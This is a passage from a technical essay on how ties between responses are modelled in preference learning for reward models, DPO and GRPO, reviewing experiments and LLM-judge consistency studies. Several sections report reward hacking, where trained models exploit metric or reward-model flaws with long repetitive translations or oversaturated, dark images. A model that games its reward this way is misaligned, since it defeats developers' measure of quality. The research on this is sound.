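| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 5.05 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Halving every gap has the same effect on the optimised language model as doubling β, so a developer who tunes β would correct for it without noticing. But the Rao–Kupper errors change the gaps by different proportions, so no choice of β can undo them.

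Theorem 4.3 is exact when each prompt has one pair. With three responses, the two smaller fitted gaps must sum to the largest, but the gaps from the theorem's formula don't. True gaps of 1, 1 and 2 become 0.77, 0.77 and 1.61, but 0.77 + 0.77 is 1.54. The fitted gaps are therefore a compromise between the formula's values, though the mismatch is small in this example.

The assumption about random choices matters more. Under the Rao–Kupper model, a judge who has to choose could go by the sign of the gap they perceive, noise included. They would then pick x with probability σ(d), which is the Bradley–Terry model, and training would recover the gap of 1 exactly. So removing the tie option loses information if judges choose at random on pairs they would have called ties, but gains information if they follow a faint impression on those pairs.

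Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a tie is evidence that two items are close. Under Davidson's model, when there are only two players, the number of ties between them has no effect on the estimated gap. Herbert David questioned this, and Edwards (2025) agrees with his objection in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*. In an example from that paper, one player wins 32 games, loses 8 and draws 32. Counting each draw as half a win for each player gives a score of 48 to 24, a strength ratio of 2 and a gap of 0.69. Davidson's model estimates the gap from only the 32 wins and 8 losses, which gives a ratio of 4 and a gap of 1.39. The Rao–Kupper model fits the same 72 games perfectly with ν = 3.16 and a gap of 0.93.

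Results for a single pair can't settle which gap is right, because Davidson's and Rao–Kupper's models each have two free parameters and the pair provides only two independent frequencies to fit. Edwards points out that one could test such models on three items, since Davidson's model requires the win-to-loss odds for A against C to equal the odds for A against B times the odds for B against C. The test would need a lot of data because the models' predictions can be close. If the Rao–Kupper gaps are 1 between neighboring responses and 2 between the best and worst, the best response wins 94.3% of its decisive comparisons with the worst, while Davidson's rule predicts 95.0%.

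Ties may also depend on how good both responses are, not only on the gap between them. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) studies correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move. For a given rating difference, draws become more likely as the players' average strength rises, until they are nearly inevitable. If excellent responses are similarly hard to separate, half-counting would shrink the reward gaps among them. Under Davidson's model, it multiplies small gaps by the share of equally good pairs that don't tie, so gaps shrink to a half when 50% of such pairs tie and to a tenth when 90% do.

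### What optimisation does with a small gap

In the vaccine example, the judge couldn't tell a and b apart, but half-counting left a gap of 0.756 between them. At β = 0.1, the optimal language model multiplies the odds of a against b by e^7.56, or about 1,900. At β = 0.7, the factor is only 2.9.

A dead-zone loss doesn't solve this problem. It lets the rewards of two tied responses differ by up to the full threshold, and at β = 0.1 a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about 22,000. Rewards can therefore reproduce every label and still lead to a model that almost never gives one of two tied responses.

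Raising β has limited benefit because the exponential has no threshold. Suppose a developer wants gaps too small to notice to change the odds by at most a factor of 2. With a threshold of δ, β must be at least δ/ln 2, or about 1.44δ. But then a gap of two thresholds, which the judge would notice easily, changes the odds by at most a factor of 4. To ignore ties while responding strongly to strict labels, a developer would have to transform the rewards before optimisation or use a different objective.

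Some training methods discard the size of the gap. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. For a group of two, the results are always +1 and −1, whether the gap was 0.001 or 10. A group of just a and b would produce as strong a push as a group of just a and c.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true utility plus noise and points out that the division magnifies the noise when the utilities are close. Its experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a Bradley–Terry reward, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the creative writing win rate on another benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%. The number of distinct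 answers on a test of novelty fell from 5.28 to 2.08 in training with the division and to 2.28 without it, so most of the loss of variety had other causes.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) describes the same problem in image generation and calls it "illusory advantage". Reward models often gave nearly identical scores to similar images, and GRPO turned those small differences into large updates. As training continued, the scores rose while the images got worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colours and another to unnaturally dark images.

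To fix this, they compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. They report that this greatly reduced the problem, and comparing similar images directly may well be more reliable than scoring them separately. But their comparison model picks a winner in every pair, so near-identical images still get different win rates. If the model could declare ties, and each tie counted as half a win, all the images in an indistinguishable group would have a 50% win rate, and there would be no reward differences for training to amplify.

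### Are the differences real?

The worry is that optimisation exploits differences that the labels don't support. In the vaccine example, the labels arguably do support the difference, because the hidden order puts a above b. A language model that favours a is then favouring the better response, even though nobody could tell by comparing a with b alone.

The reply is right about the direction of the gap if the judge's ties come from a threshold, the verdicts are reliable, and training keeps the ties. It doesn't justify the size of the gap, which the labels barely constrain within a single threshold. Even when *a* is slightly better, a model that almost always gives *a* loses a lot of variety for an improvement that readers may not notice.

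If a dataset has only one pair per prompt and that pair is a tie, the labels give no evidence of an order between the two responses, so any gap between their rewards comes from what the network learned on other prompts. The gap may reflect a real regularity, such as the value of clarifications, or a mistake that was never tested against the labels. The same is true of b's reward when developers drop b's ties.

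Noise can also make equally good responses appear to have a hidden order. Suppose three responses are equally good, and the judge ties each pair half the time and otherwise picks a side at random. The chance of the vaccine pattern, with exactly one strict label and two ties, is 3 × ½ × ¼, or 37.5%. For those prompts, half-counting would put gaps of 0.756 between equally good responses.

A single set of three verdicts is weak evidence either way. Under the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3, the vaccine labels have a probability of 6.25% if all three responses are equally good. With the best-fitting rewards, their probability is 12.4%, only about twice as high.

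More comparisons can distinguish between the two explanations. A developer could ask the judge to compare a and b with further responses and look at the cases where their results differ, such as when a beats the new response and b ties with it. If a and b are equally good, each is equally likely to do better in such a case, so the chance that a does better in five in a row is 1 in 32. If a is better by a real but unnoticeable amount, it should do better in most of them.

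## Experiments that give ties to reward models

The calculations above treated each response's reward as a free parameter, but in practice a network has to compute rewards from text. Since 2024, several groups have tested how ties affect such networks. In most of these experiments, the ties came from automatic scores or language models rather than from people who compared two responses and saw no difference.

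### Adding tied pairs to DPO

Chen and colleagues added tied pairs to DPO in two translation tasks and one summarization task. For Chinese–English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summarization, they trained a DPO model on an existing dataset of compared summaries, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie.

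Plain DPO requires a winner in every pair, so for tied translations the one with the slightly higher BLEURT score was labeled the winner. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO were trained on the same pairs, labeled as ties. The table gives each method's best result over a range of β, along with the KL divergence from the starting model. Where several settings shared the best BLEURT score, it shows the one with the lowest KL. It leaves out one translation run of DPO on clear pairs, at β = 0.1. That run had the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, but its translations were three times as long as the references, and it did worse than the starting model on two other quality metrics.

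| Training | Translation: BLEURT | KL | Summaries: win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, ties added | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| Rao–Kupper, ties added | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson, ties added | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

The starting translation model scored 61.6, so adding ties reduced plain DPO's improvement by about a tenth. The two tie-aware versions kept the full improvement and stayed much closer to the starting model. For summaries, the differences are clearer at similar KL. At a KL of about 10, DPO on clear pairs won 63.7% of comparisons with human-written summaries and the Davidson version won 67.2%. Plain DPO with ties won about 58% at KLs of 8 and 17. Each win rate was measured on 256 summaries, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points. Every experiment used a single random seed.

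Results differed on the French–English task, which had only about 800 pairs of each kind. All four methods reached BLEURT scores between 76.4 and 76.6. But on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference, plain DPO with ties reached 39.1, while the Rao–Kupper version never exceeded 36.1. At β = 1.2, the Rao–Kupper model's translations were 57% longer than the references and its BLEU was 24.4. Chen and colleagues attribute long, repetitive translations of this kind to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the metric, so modelling ties did not reliably prevent the problem.

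It makes sense that ties keep the model near its starting point, because if a tied pair has a true win probability of 50%, the ideal DPO model leaves the ratio of the two responses' probabilities unchanged. Plain DPO approximates this because the sign of a tiny BLEURT difference is close to random, so its ties act like half-wins. With fixed parameters, all three losses therefore favor equal rewards for tied responses, although the Rao–Kupper model describes a threshold.

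### The win-or-tie test

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could tell ties from clear preferences, using 3,980 held-out pairs of each kind. They computed the reward gap for each pair and predicted a win or a tie, whichever was more probable under the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula.

This is a test for a threshold representation. With Rao–Kupper's ν at 3, a tie is more probable than a win for the better response when

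8 / (1 + 3e^d) > 1, which means d < ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

The classifier therefore calls a pair tied when the rewards differ by less than 0.85. The Davidson classifier does the same with a threshold of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. At β = 0.1, the accuracies were:

| Training | Threshold | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 0.85 | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO, ties added | 0.85 | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
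| Rao–Kupper, ties added | 0.85 | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| Davidson, ties added | 1.39 | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. DPO without ties had much larger reward gaps, but a larger threshold would probably not have raised its low score much, because its gaps on tied and clear pairs overlapped heavily. The gaps on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, and those on clear pairs averaged 8.2 with a standard deviation of 12.0. Under the Rao–Kupper version, the standard deviation on tied pairs was 1.3.

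Even the best models got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, although these labels always have a threshold representation. Each sentence contributes one clear pair and one tied pair, and BLEURT scores with a suitable threshold reproduce both labels. The errors must therefore come from the network's difficulty in predicting BLEURT differences from text. Because these labels never violate the semiorder conditions, the experiment does not show how a reward model handles labels that do.

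### Ties labelled by language models

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* used Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons, which has no tie labels, and asked two open models, Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b, whether the two responses in each pair were equally good. Llama answered yes for 847 pairs (about 0.5%) and Qwen for 3,553 (about 2%). Human judges declare ties far more often, as the 18% and 26% rates in the introduction show. The wording may partly explain this, because "equally good" describes exact equality, and a judge who can't tell which response is better could reasonably answer no.

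Training on the whole dataset would have shown little of the ties' effect because there were so few of them, so the experiment used smaller sets with varying shares of ties. These were used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model, once with plain DPO and once with a Rao–Kupper loss with ν = 5. One of the two large models labelled the ties and the other judged the results. The Rao–Kupper version's win rate over plain DPO rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when every pair was a tie.

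That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. At the start of DPO training the model is identical to its reference model, so every reward gap is zero, which is where the Rao–Kupper loss for a tie has its minimum and its gradient is zero. A model trained only on ties should therefore hardly change. Plain DPO learned to favour the recorded winner in pairs that a language model had judged equally good. The comparison therefore suggests that training on near-arbitrary winners is worse than not training, but it doesn't show that the model trained on ties learned anything from them.

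The paper also tries to correct the bias that forced choices introduce, without using tie labels. On a 160-million-parameter model, the correction with ν = 5 raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.3% to 60.4%. All four accuracies in this experiment are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test set of 240 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points for each accuracy. On the larger model, the corrected version beat plain DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen.

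It is also unclear why the correction helps. Forced choices make fitted gaps too small, so a correction should make them larger. But the published algorithm subtracts the bias, which is negative for a positive gap. This enlarges the gap inside the loss, so training reaches the observed win rate at a smaller reward gap. With ν = 5, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.58 under ordinary training and 0.33 under the algorithm as written. Any improvement in accuracy must have another cause, such as smaller updates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

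Both 2024 papers list the lack of human tie labels as a limitation. The version of MultiPref described in the introduction has more than 10,000 such labels, but Kaufmann and colleagues dropped them.

### Equal rewards as a defence against reward hacking

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses ties for a different purpose, to keep video generators from exploiting features that the reward model overvalues. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training teaches the reward model to score good videos above bad ones, but it doesn't limit how much the scores of good videos can differ. If a few good videos score unusually high because of an irrelevant feature, the generator will learn to produce that feature.

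Their annotators watched one video at a time and marked it as a pass or a fail on a criterion such as whether bodies looked deformed. Every pass then counts as better than every fail, and any two passes count as tied. Two fails get no label, because one may be much worse than the other. The training set had 350,000 strict pairs and 150,000 ties, often between videos made from different prompts. The loss counts each tie as half a win for each video, as in the previous section.

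The ties here are transitive, and a reward of 1 for every pass and 0 for every fail represents the labels exactly, so pulling tied rewards toward equality doesn't conflict with any strict label.

Lian and colleagues used a version of GRPO to train a video generator on each reward model. Human fidelity is a benchmark score for how realistic people look in the videos, and motion quality is the score from a separate reward model, VideoAlign.

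| Reward model's loss | Accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no ties | 77.63% | 0.8693 | 0.1719 |
| Tie model, pass and fail ties | 77.78% | 0.8700 | 0.0690 |
| Half-wins, pass ties only | 78.27% | 0.8999 | 0.3302 |

The original generator scored 0.8426 and −0.0980. Ties among passes therefore barely changed the reward model's accuracy but noticeably improved the videos. Human fidelity also rose, from 0.8666 to 0.8861, in a repeat of the comparison with a different reward model design. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of reward gaps, so it can't show the change that mattered here.

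The middle row follows VideoAlign, whose annotators could declare ties and whose loss has a separate tie outcome. This row is harder to interpret because the experiment changed the loss and added 150,000 ties between fails at the same time, and either change could explain the weaker result.

Lian and colleagues also found that their loss gave the top-ranked videos less extreme rewards after GRPO rescaled the rewards within each group. This works when a group contains some fails, because they keep the standard deviation large. In a group of eight passes, dividing by the standard deviation would magnify any remaining small differences in reward.

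One proposed test for whether two passes should count as a tie is whether a shared pass means "identical underlying quality, or merely a negligible difference". These two cases need different treatment when negligible differences can add up to a noticeable one, as in the vaccine example.

### Learning how strong a preference is

Another line of work collects information about the size of reward gaps. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask a judge which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for a over b is stronger than the preference for c over d, the first reward gap should be larger than the second. Their loss for the stronger pair is

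−log σ(r(a) − r(b) − m),

where m is the model's current reward gap for the weaker pair, clipped to a fixed range and treated as a constant. With m = 1, a gap of 1 for the stronger pair has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.31 under Bradley–Terry, so training pushes that pair further apart.

They first derived the strength labels from the scores in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rate responses. Then they had GPT-4.1 label 5,000 preferences directly. In the second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with their method won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, as scored by a larger reward model. A version that used the UltraFeedback score differences as margins won 56.9%. Accuracy on held-out preferences was 63.0% with their method and 62.8% with plain DPO.

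In the first experiment, one way of choosing which preferences to compare raised accuracy from 71% to 80%. Accuracy did not fall when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with random ones, so the gain probably came from the choice of pairs. But the win rate of the variant that produced the best responses did fall with noisier labels.

ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method, infers preference strength from signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when a preference is strong. It sorts each judge's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster answers larger reward gaps. An artificial comparison with a gap of zero is placed last to keep all the other gaps positive. The method compares times only within one judge's answers, so that it doesn't mistake fast reading for strong preferences. In experiments with simulated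 response times, it matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the times removed this advantage.

Both methods require more than an order-only representation, because the model must correctly order the gaps between rewards as well as the rewards themselves. This could determine much of the spacing between rewards that ties and strict labels leave open. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of preference strength determine utilities up to a change of scale and origin.

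Ties would fit into this framework. A threshold representation exists exactly when some assignment of rewards makes the gap for every strictly ranked pair larger than the gap for every tied pair, so each strict label paired with a tie is already a comparison of strengths. Neither paper uses ties this way. Chittepu and colleagues discarded the 7.9% of strength comparisons that GPT-4.1 called tied. Those ties suggest that differences in preference strength can also be too small to notice.

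### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models that includes 102 prompts with several equally valid answers. For example, red and green are both right answers to "Name a color of the rainbow", while brown is wrong. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

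Write c_max and c_min for the highest and lowest rewards among right answers, and w_max for the highest reward among wrong ones. If the gap runs from the worst right answer to the best wrong one, the second condition is

c_min − w_max > c_max − c_min.

The left side is the smallest strict gap and the right side is the largest tied gap. Any threshold δ that reproduces the labels must be at least the largest tied gap and smaller than the smallest strict gap. Such a δ exists exactly when the condition holds, so the condition tests whether the model's rewards are a threshold representation of the labels for that prompt.

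Suppose the rewards are 2.0 for red, 1.6 for green and 1.1 for blue, so the spread among the right answers is 0.9. If brown gets −0.2, the gap between blue and brown is 1.3, and a threshold of 1 reproduces all the labels. If brown gets 0.5, every right answer still ranks above it, but the gap is only 0.6 and no threshold works. An order-only representation is therefore enough for the first part of the score, but the second part needs a threshold.

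The table shows the scores Malik and colleagues report for some leading models. The scores are from 2025, before the current generation of models.

| Model | Type | Ties | Average of all six subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | Language model as judge | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Databricks PGRM | Reward model | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
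| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Language model as judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the best average is not among the best on ties. With 102 prompts, differences of a few points mean little. The score also mixes the two conditions, so a score of 88 doesn't mean that a threshold works for 88% of prompts. Judges that rate answers from 1 to 10 may also find it easier to score well, since they often give several answers the same rating, and the spread among right answers is then zero.

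Malik and colleagues trained the model that scored 88.3 with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so a reward model can do well on Ties without a tie-aware loss. The training data mattered a great deal. Reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. Across 113 reward models, Ties scores predicted performance in choosing the best of 16 responses less well than scores on most other subsets. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the downstream tasks, none of which directly requires the same skill.

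The rainbow ties are not just-noticeable-difference ties, because they are transitive and a judge can easily tell red from green. A model can also pass with a different threshold on every prompt. But the same inequality would work for ties between nearly indistinguishable responses. For the vaccine labels a ~ b, b ~ c and a ≻ c, a reward model passes exactly when b's reward lies strictly between those of a and c.

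## Whether real labels satisfy the semiorder conditions

The experiments with reward models hardly test the semiorder conditions, because most of their labels could not violate them. Violations can occur in labels from separate pairwise judgements, and psychologists have looked for them in people's choices. For AI comparisons, the most direct evidence comes from language models acting as judges, and it covers only three items at a time.

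### Tests on people

Because a person's verdicts vary, a test has to use frequencies. A standard approach, described by Davis-Stober and colleagues, assumes that the person's preferences at any moment form an order of some type, such as a semiorder, but that the order may change from one comparison to the next. The chance of a ≻ b is the total probability of the orders that put a above b. The model does not fix these probabilities, so the test is whether any choice of them could produce the observed frequencies.

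Each type of order limits the frequencies in its own way. In a weak order, a ≻ c implies a ≻ b or b ≻ c, so a mixture of weak orders must satisfy

P(a ≻ c) ≤ P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c).

Suppose a judge of the three vaccine explanations prefers a to c 90% of the time, but prefers a to b and b to c only 10% of the time each. No mixture of weak orders gives these frequencies. A mixture of semiorders can, but it has to satisfy two other conditions, which follow from the longer Scott–Suppes axioms:

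P(a ≻ b) + P(c ≻ d) ≤ 1 + P(a ≻ d) + P(c ≻ b)
P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c) ≤ 1 + P(a ≻ d) + P(d ≻ c)

A judge who always shows the two-pairs pattern breaks the upper condition, because the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. A judge who always shows the chain-and-outsider pattern breaks the lower one in the same way. According to *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015), the complete set of conditions has 563 inequalities for semiorders on four options and more than 75,000 for weak orders on five, which is why these studies use so few options. Observed frequencies can fall slightly outside the limits by chance, so researchers test whether they fall further outside than sampling error would explain.

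Regenwetter and Davis-Stober tested weak orders with five options in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences* (2012). They found that people's choices were consistent with weak orders, as long as the order could vary. They suggest that researchers explain why preferences "appear to be weakly ordered" instead of developing new models of intransitive choice. Every weak order is a semiorder, so choices that fit a mixture of weak orders also fit a mixture of semiorders. They had tested semiorders and interval orders directly in *Ternary Paired Comparisons Induced by Semi- or Interval Order Preferences* (2011), using four options, the smallest number that allows either forbidden pattern.

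This is encouraging for scalar rewards, but less so than it sounds, because a reward model gives each response one fixed number, while under the tested model people may rank the options differently from one comparison to the next. The test also uses only the frequencies for each pair, so it can't detect which verdicts occur together. For example, a judge might give the two-pairs labels in half of all sessions and call everything tied in the other half. Then a beats b in half the sessions, c beats d in half the sessions, and every other pair is always tied. A judge who alternates between two semiorders, one with only a ≻ b and one with only c ≻ d, produces the same frequencies. The first judge therefore passes the test, even though their labels violate the semiorder conditions in half of all sessions.

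Birnbaum contrasts this approach with one in which a person has fixed true preferences within each block of trials and random errors cause the variation. It then makes sense to examine all the labels from one block together, which would catch the judge in the example. The fixed-preference model seems better for preference labels, since a developer who trains one reward on them already assumes stable underlying preferences.

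### Whether ties mark small differences

If ties come from a threshold, they should become more common as the difference between two items shrinks. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) provides some evidence from the chatbot comparison site Arena. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It was 21.1% among the close pairs, in which the better model won at most 60% of the decisive votes. Across all 34 pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the winning margin was −0.575, so the margin accounts for about a third of the variation in tie rates.

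A threshold does predict more ties between closely matched models, but these rates describe pairs of models rather than pairs of responses. Lee found that voters almost never judged the same two models on the same prompt twice. Two models can be evenly matched overall because their responses are hard to tell apart, or because each clearly wins on half of the prompts, and only the first case should produce many ties. There were also only six close pairs, and Davidson's model, which has no perceptual threshold, also predicts more ties between evenly matched competitors.

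Data with many votes on the same prompt would give a sharper test. Lee also analyses Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of image preferences in which 5,016 combinations of a prompt and two models have at least ten decisive votes. Voters could report that they saw no difference, but this analysis excludes those votes, so it gives no tie rates to compare with the margins.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s three-day retest, participants preferred the same response again in 68.0% of the 75 repeated pairs. The share was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called one slightly better.

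The difference between the two kinds of preference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. None of the 75 pairs was originally a tie, so the retest can't show whether people repeat their ties. It does show how unreliable a single label is. If each label has a 68% chance of coming back the same, and the labels are independent, all six labels on a set of four responses will come back the same only 10% of the time.

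Neither dataset could show a violation of the semiorder conditions, because Arena's voters and the memory study's participants saw only two responses per prompt.

### Language-model judges and transitivity

Language-model judges are cheap enough to compare every pair in a set, and several groups have checked their labels for consistency. They have usually taken a weak order as the standard. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, define two kinds of inconsistency among three responses:

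- **Circular:** x ≻ y and y ≻ z, but the judge does not prefer x to z.
- **Inequality:** x ~ y and y ~ z, but x and z are not tied.

This division happens to match the one semiorder theory implies. A threshold predicts the inequality kind, which is the vaccine pattern, but no threshold can explain the circular kind, which covers strict cycles and chains of strict preferences whose ends are tied.

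In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues had each judge compare every pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the outcomes differed. With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7% of the sets of four responses contained at least one inconsistency of either kind, compared with 7.2% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 32.4% for one with 3 billion. Most of the inconsistencies involved ties, 85–90% of them according to the summary of this work in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026). So most of what *TrustJudge* reports as inconsistency is compatible with one reward per response and a threshold.

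The proposed remedy is to break the ties. One version sums the judge's probabilities for each outcome across the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. For GPT-4o, this reduced the inconsistent sets from 11.7% to 2.8% and raised agreement with the reference labels from 78.7% to 81.5%. The gain in agreement suggests that small differences in the judge's probabilities carry real information about pairs that would otherwise be labeled ties, much as a hidden order does.

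*TrustJudge* also lets users declare a tie whenever two scores differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. This rule is a threshold representation, with the tolerance as the threshold. The ties it produces will often be intransitive, and intransitive ties are errors under the paper's own definition.

### Distance from a weak order

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measure how far a judge's verdicts are from a weak order. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both presentation orders, giving 30 verdicts, and may declare ties. The score is the smallest number of verdicts that must change to make the set a weak order. The six answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version.

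Feng and colleagues treat this distance as a lower bound on the judge's errors. That holds if a tie means the answers are equally good, but not if it means only that the judge noticed no difference. Suppose six answers have utilities of 3.0, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and a perfectly consistent judge notices only gaps above 1. The judge ties each answer with its neighbours and gets every other pair right. The nearest weak order groups the answers into three tied pairs, which changes two of the five ties. Each pair is counted in both orders, so the judge scores 4. On the hard version, the best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.08.

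Gemini still wasn't necessarily behaving like the ideal judge, because most of its score came from verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. Each of these unstable pairs requires at least one correction, so the score is at least 15 times the share of unstable pairs.

| Judge | Version | Unstable pairs | Minimum from unstable pairs | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | 7.2% | 1.08 | 1.09 |
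| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard | 25.0% | 3.75 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | Hard | 43.6% | 6.54 | 6.70 |
| People | Easy | 14.5% | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| People | Hard | 33.2% | 4.98 | 6.52 |

The human figures come from 20 graduate-level annotators and 50 questions. On the hard version, the human labels needed about 1.5 corrections beyond the minimum, more than those of any of the 13 models in the main comparison. Some of this could come from thresholds, but the design can't separate thresholds from disagreement between annotators, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people. Each set of labels therefore mixes several judges, who may each have their own ranking.

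They attribute much of the models' instability to another cause, a judge's use of different criteria for different pairs of answers. When a model wrote a rubric for the question and used it for every pair, the share of unstable pairs fell by 16.1% and the distance by 11.0%. A judge whose criteria shift between pairs has no single utility for a reward model to learn, with or without a threshold.

### Separating the triads

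Brocai and Becker count each kind of triad separately. They had six small language models compare texts from two collections. In CLEAR, a set of school reading passages, the models chose the passage that students would find easier. In ASAP 2.0, a set of student essays, they chose the better essay. The models had no tie option, so a pair counts as tied if the verdict flipped when the texts swapped places. The table gives the share of triads that were chains with tied ends, the share with intransitive ties (the vaccine pattern), and how often a judge whose verdict flipped favoured the text shown first.

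| Judge | CLEAR: first text favoured | CLEAR: tied-end chains | CLEAR: intransitive ties | ASAP: first text favoured | ASAP: tied-end chains | ASAP: intransitive ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61% | 0.8% | 9.9% | 21% | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 3% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 89% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 2% | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 89% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 2% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
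| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 0.0% | 27.2% | 100% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 86% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

There were no strict cycles. The percentages fit totals of 243 triads per judge for CLEAR and 225 for ASAP. If those totals are right, the six judges produced about 313 triads with intransitive ties and only 20 chains with tied ends.

A judge that tied 20% of pairs at random and tossed a coin for the rest would produce strict cycles in 13% of triads, chains with tied ends in 19% and intransitive ties in 10%. GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 20% of the CLEAR pairs, and its rates were 0.0%, 0.4% and 9.5% respectively. It had about as many intransitive ties as the random judge but almost no strict cycles or chains with tied ends, the two patterns that are inconsistent with a threshold.

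There is a simple reason why ties of this kind should form a semiorder. Suppose the judge adds a fixed bonus b to whichever text comes first. Text x wins in both orders only if it wins when shown second, which requires

u(x) > u(y) + b.

If neither text is ahead by more than the position bonus b, whichever is shown first wins each time, and the pair counts as a tie. The bonus therefore acts as a threshold, although it is unrelated to the smallest difference the judge can perceive. A bonus for the second text has the same effect.

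The table fits this account well. A fixed bonus would make every flip favour the same position. In the seven cases where at least 97% of flips favoured the same position, chains with tied ends made up at most 0.4% of triads. In the other five cases, they made up 0.4% to 4.9%. The highest rate was for GPT-5.4-nano on ASAP, where 21% of flips went against the usual direction. The OpenAI models can't be run without randomness, which may explain some of the mixed flips.

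These results rule out an exact representation for many of the triads but still allow a threshold representation. The test was easy, though, because the texts were drawn at random from collections of widely varying quality, and a judge with any sense of quality would avoid most cycles. Responses that one AI model writes to the same prompt are usually much closer in quality.

### What the triad counts leave open

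A judge with no bad triads could still violate the semiorder conditions. In the two-pairs pattern, each of the four groups of three items has one strict label and two ties, which makes it a vaccine pattern. The chain-and-outsider pattern contains three vaccine patterns and one strict chain. A triad check would pass all of these groups, so any violations would be among the intransitive ties that a threshold seems to explain.

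The triad counts do set an upper limit on the share of four-item groups that can show a forbidden pattern. If a share s of all triads are vaccine patterns, a group of four items contains 4s of them on average. A group with a forbidden pattern contains at least three, so at most 4s/3 of the groups can show one. For Ministral-3-14B on ASAP, where s is 3.6%, the limit is 4.8%. For Gemma-3-4B on the same essays, it is 39%, which rules out very little.

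Wang and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Brocai and Becker do not report how often the two patterns occur, but the labels needed to count them already exist for two of the three papers. The *TrustJudge* data contain 7,200 sets of four responses and 5,040 sets of five, with labels for every pair. SAGE's two versions contain 19,500 groups of four answers for each model judge. A researcher could count the patterns in an afternoon, and could also easily replace the distance to the nearest weak order with the distance to the nearest semiorder. A computer can try all 38,703 semiorders on six items, although Doignon and Rexhep note that finding the nearest order of a given type is computationally hard in general.

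### A test with four responses

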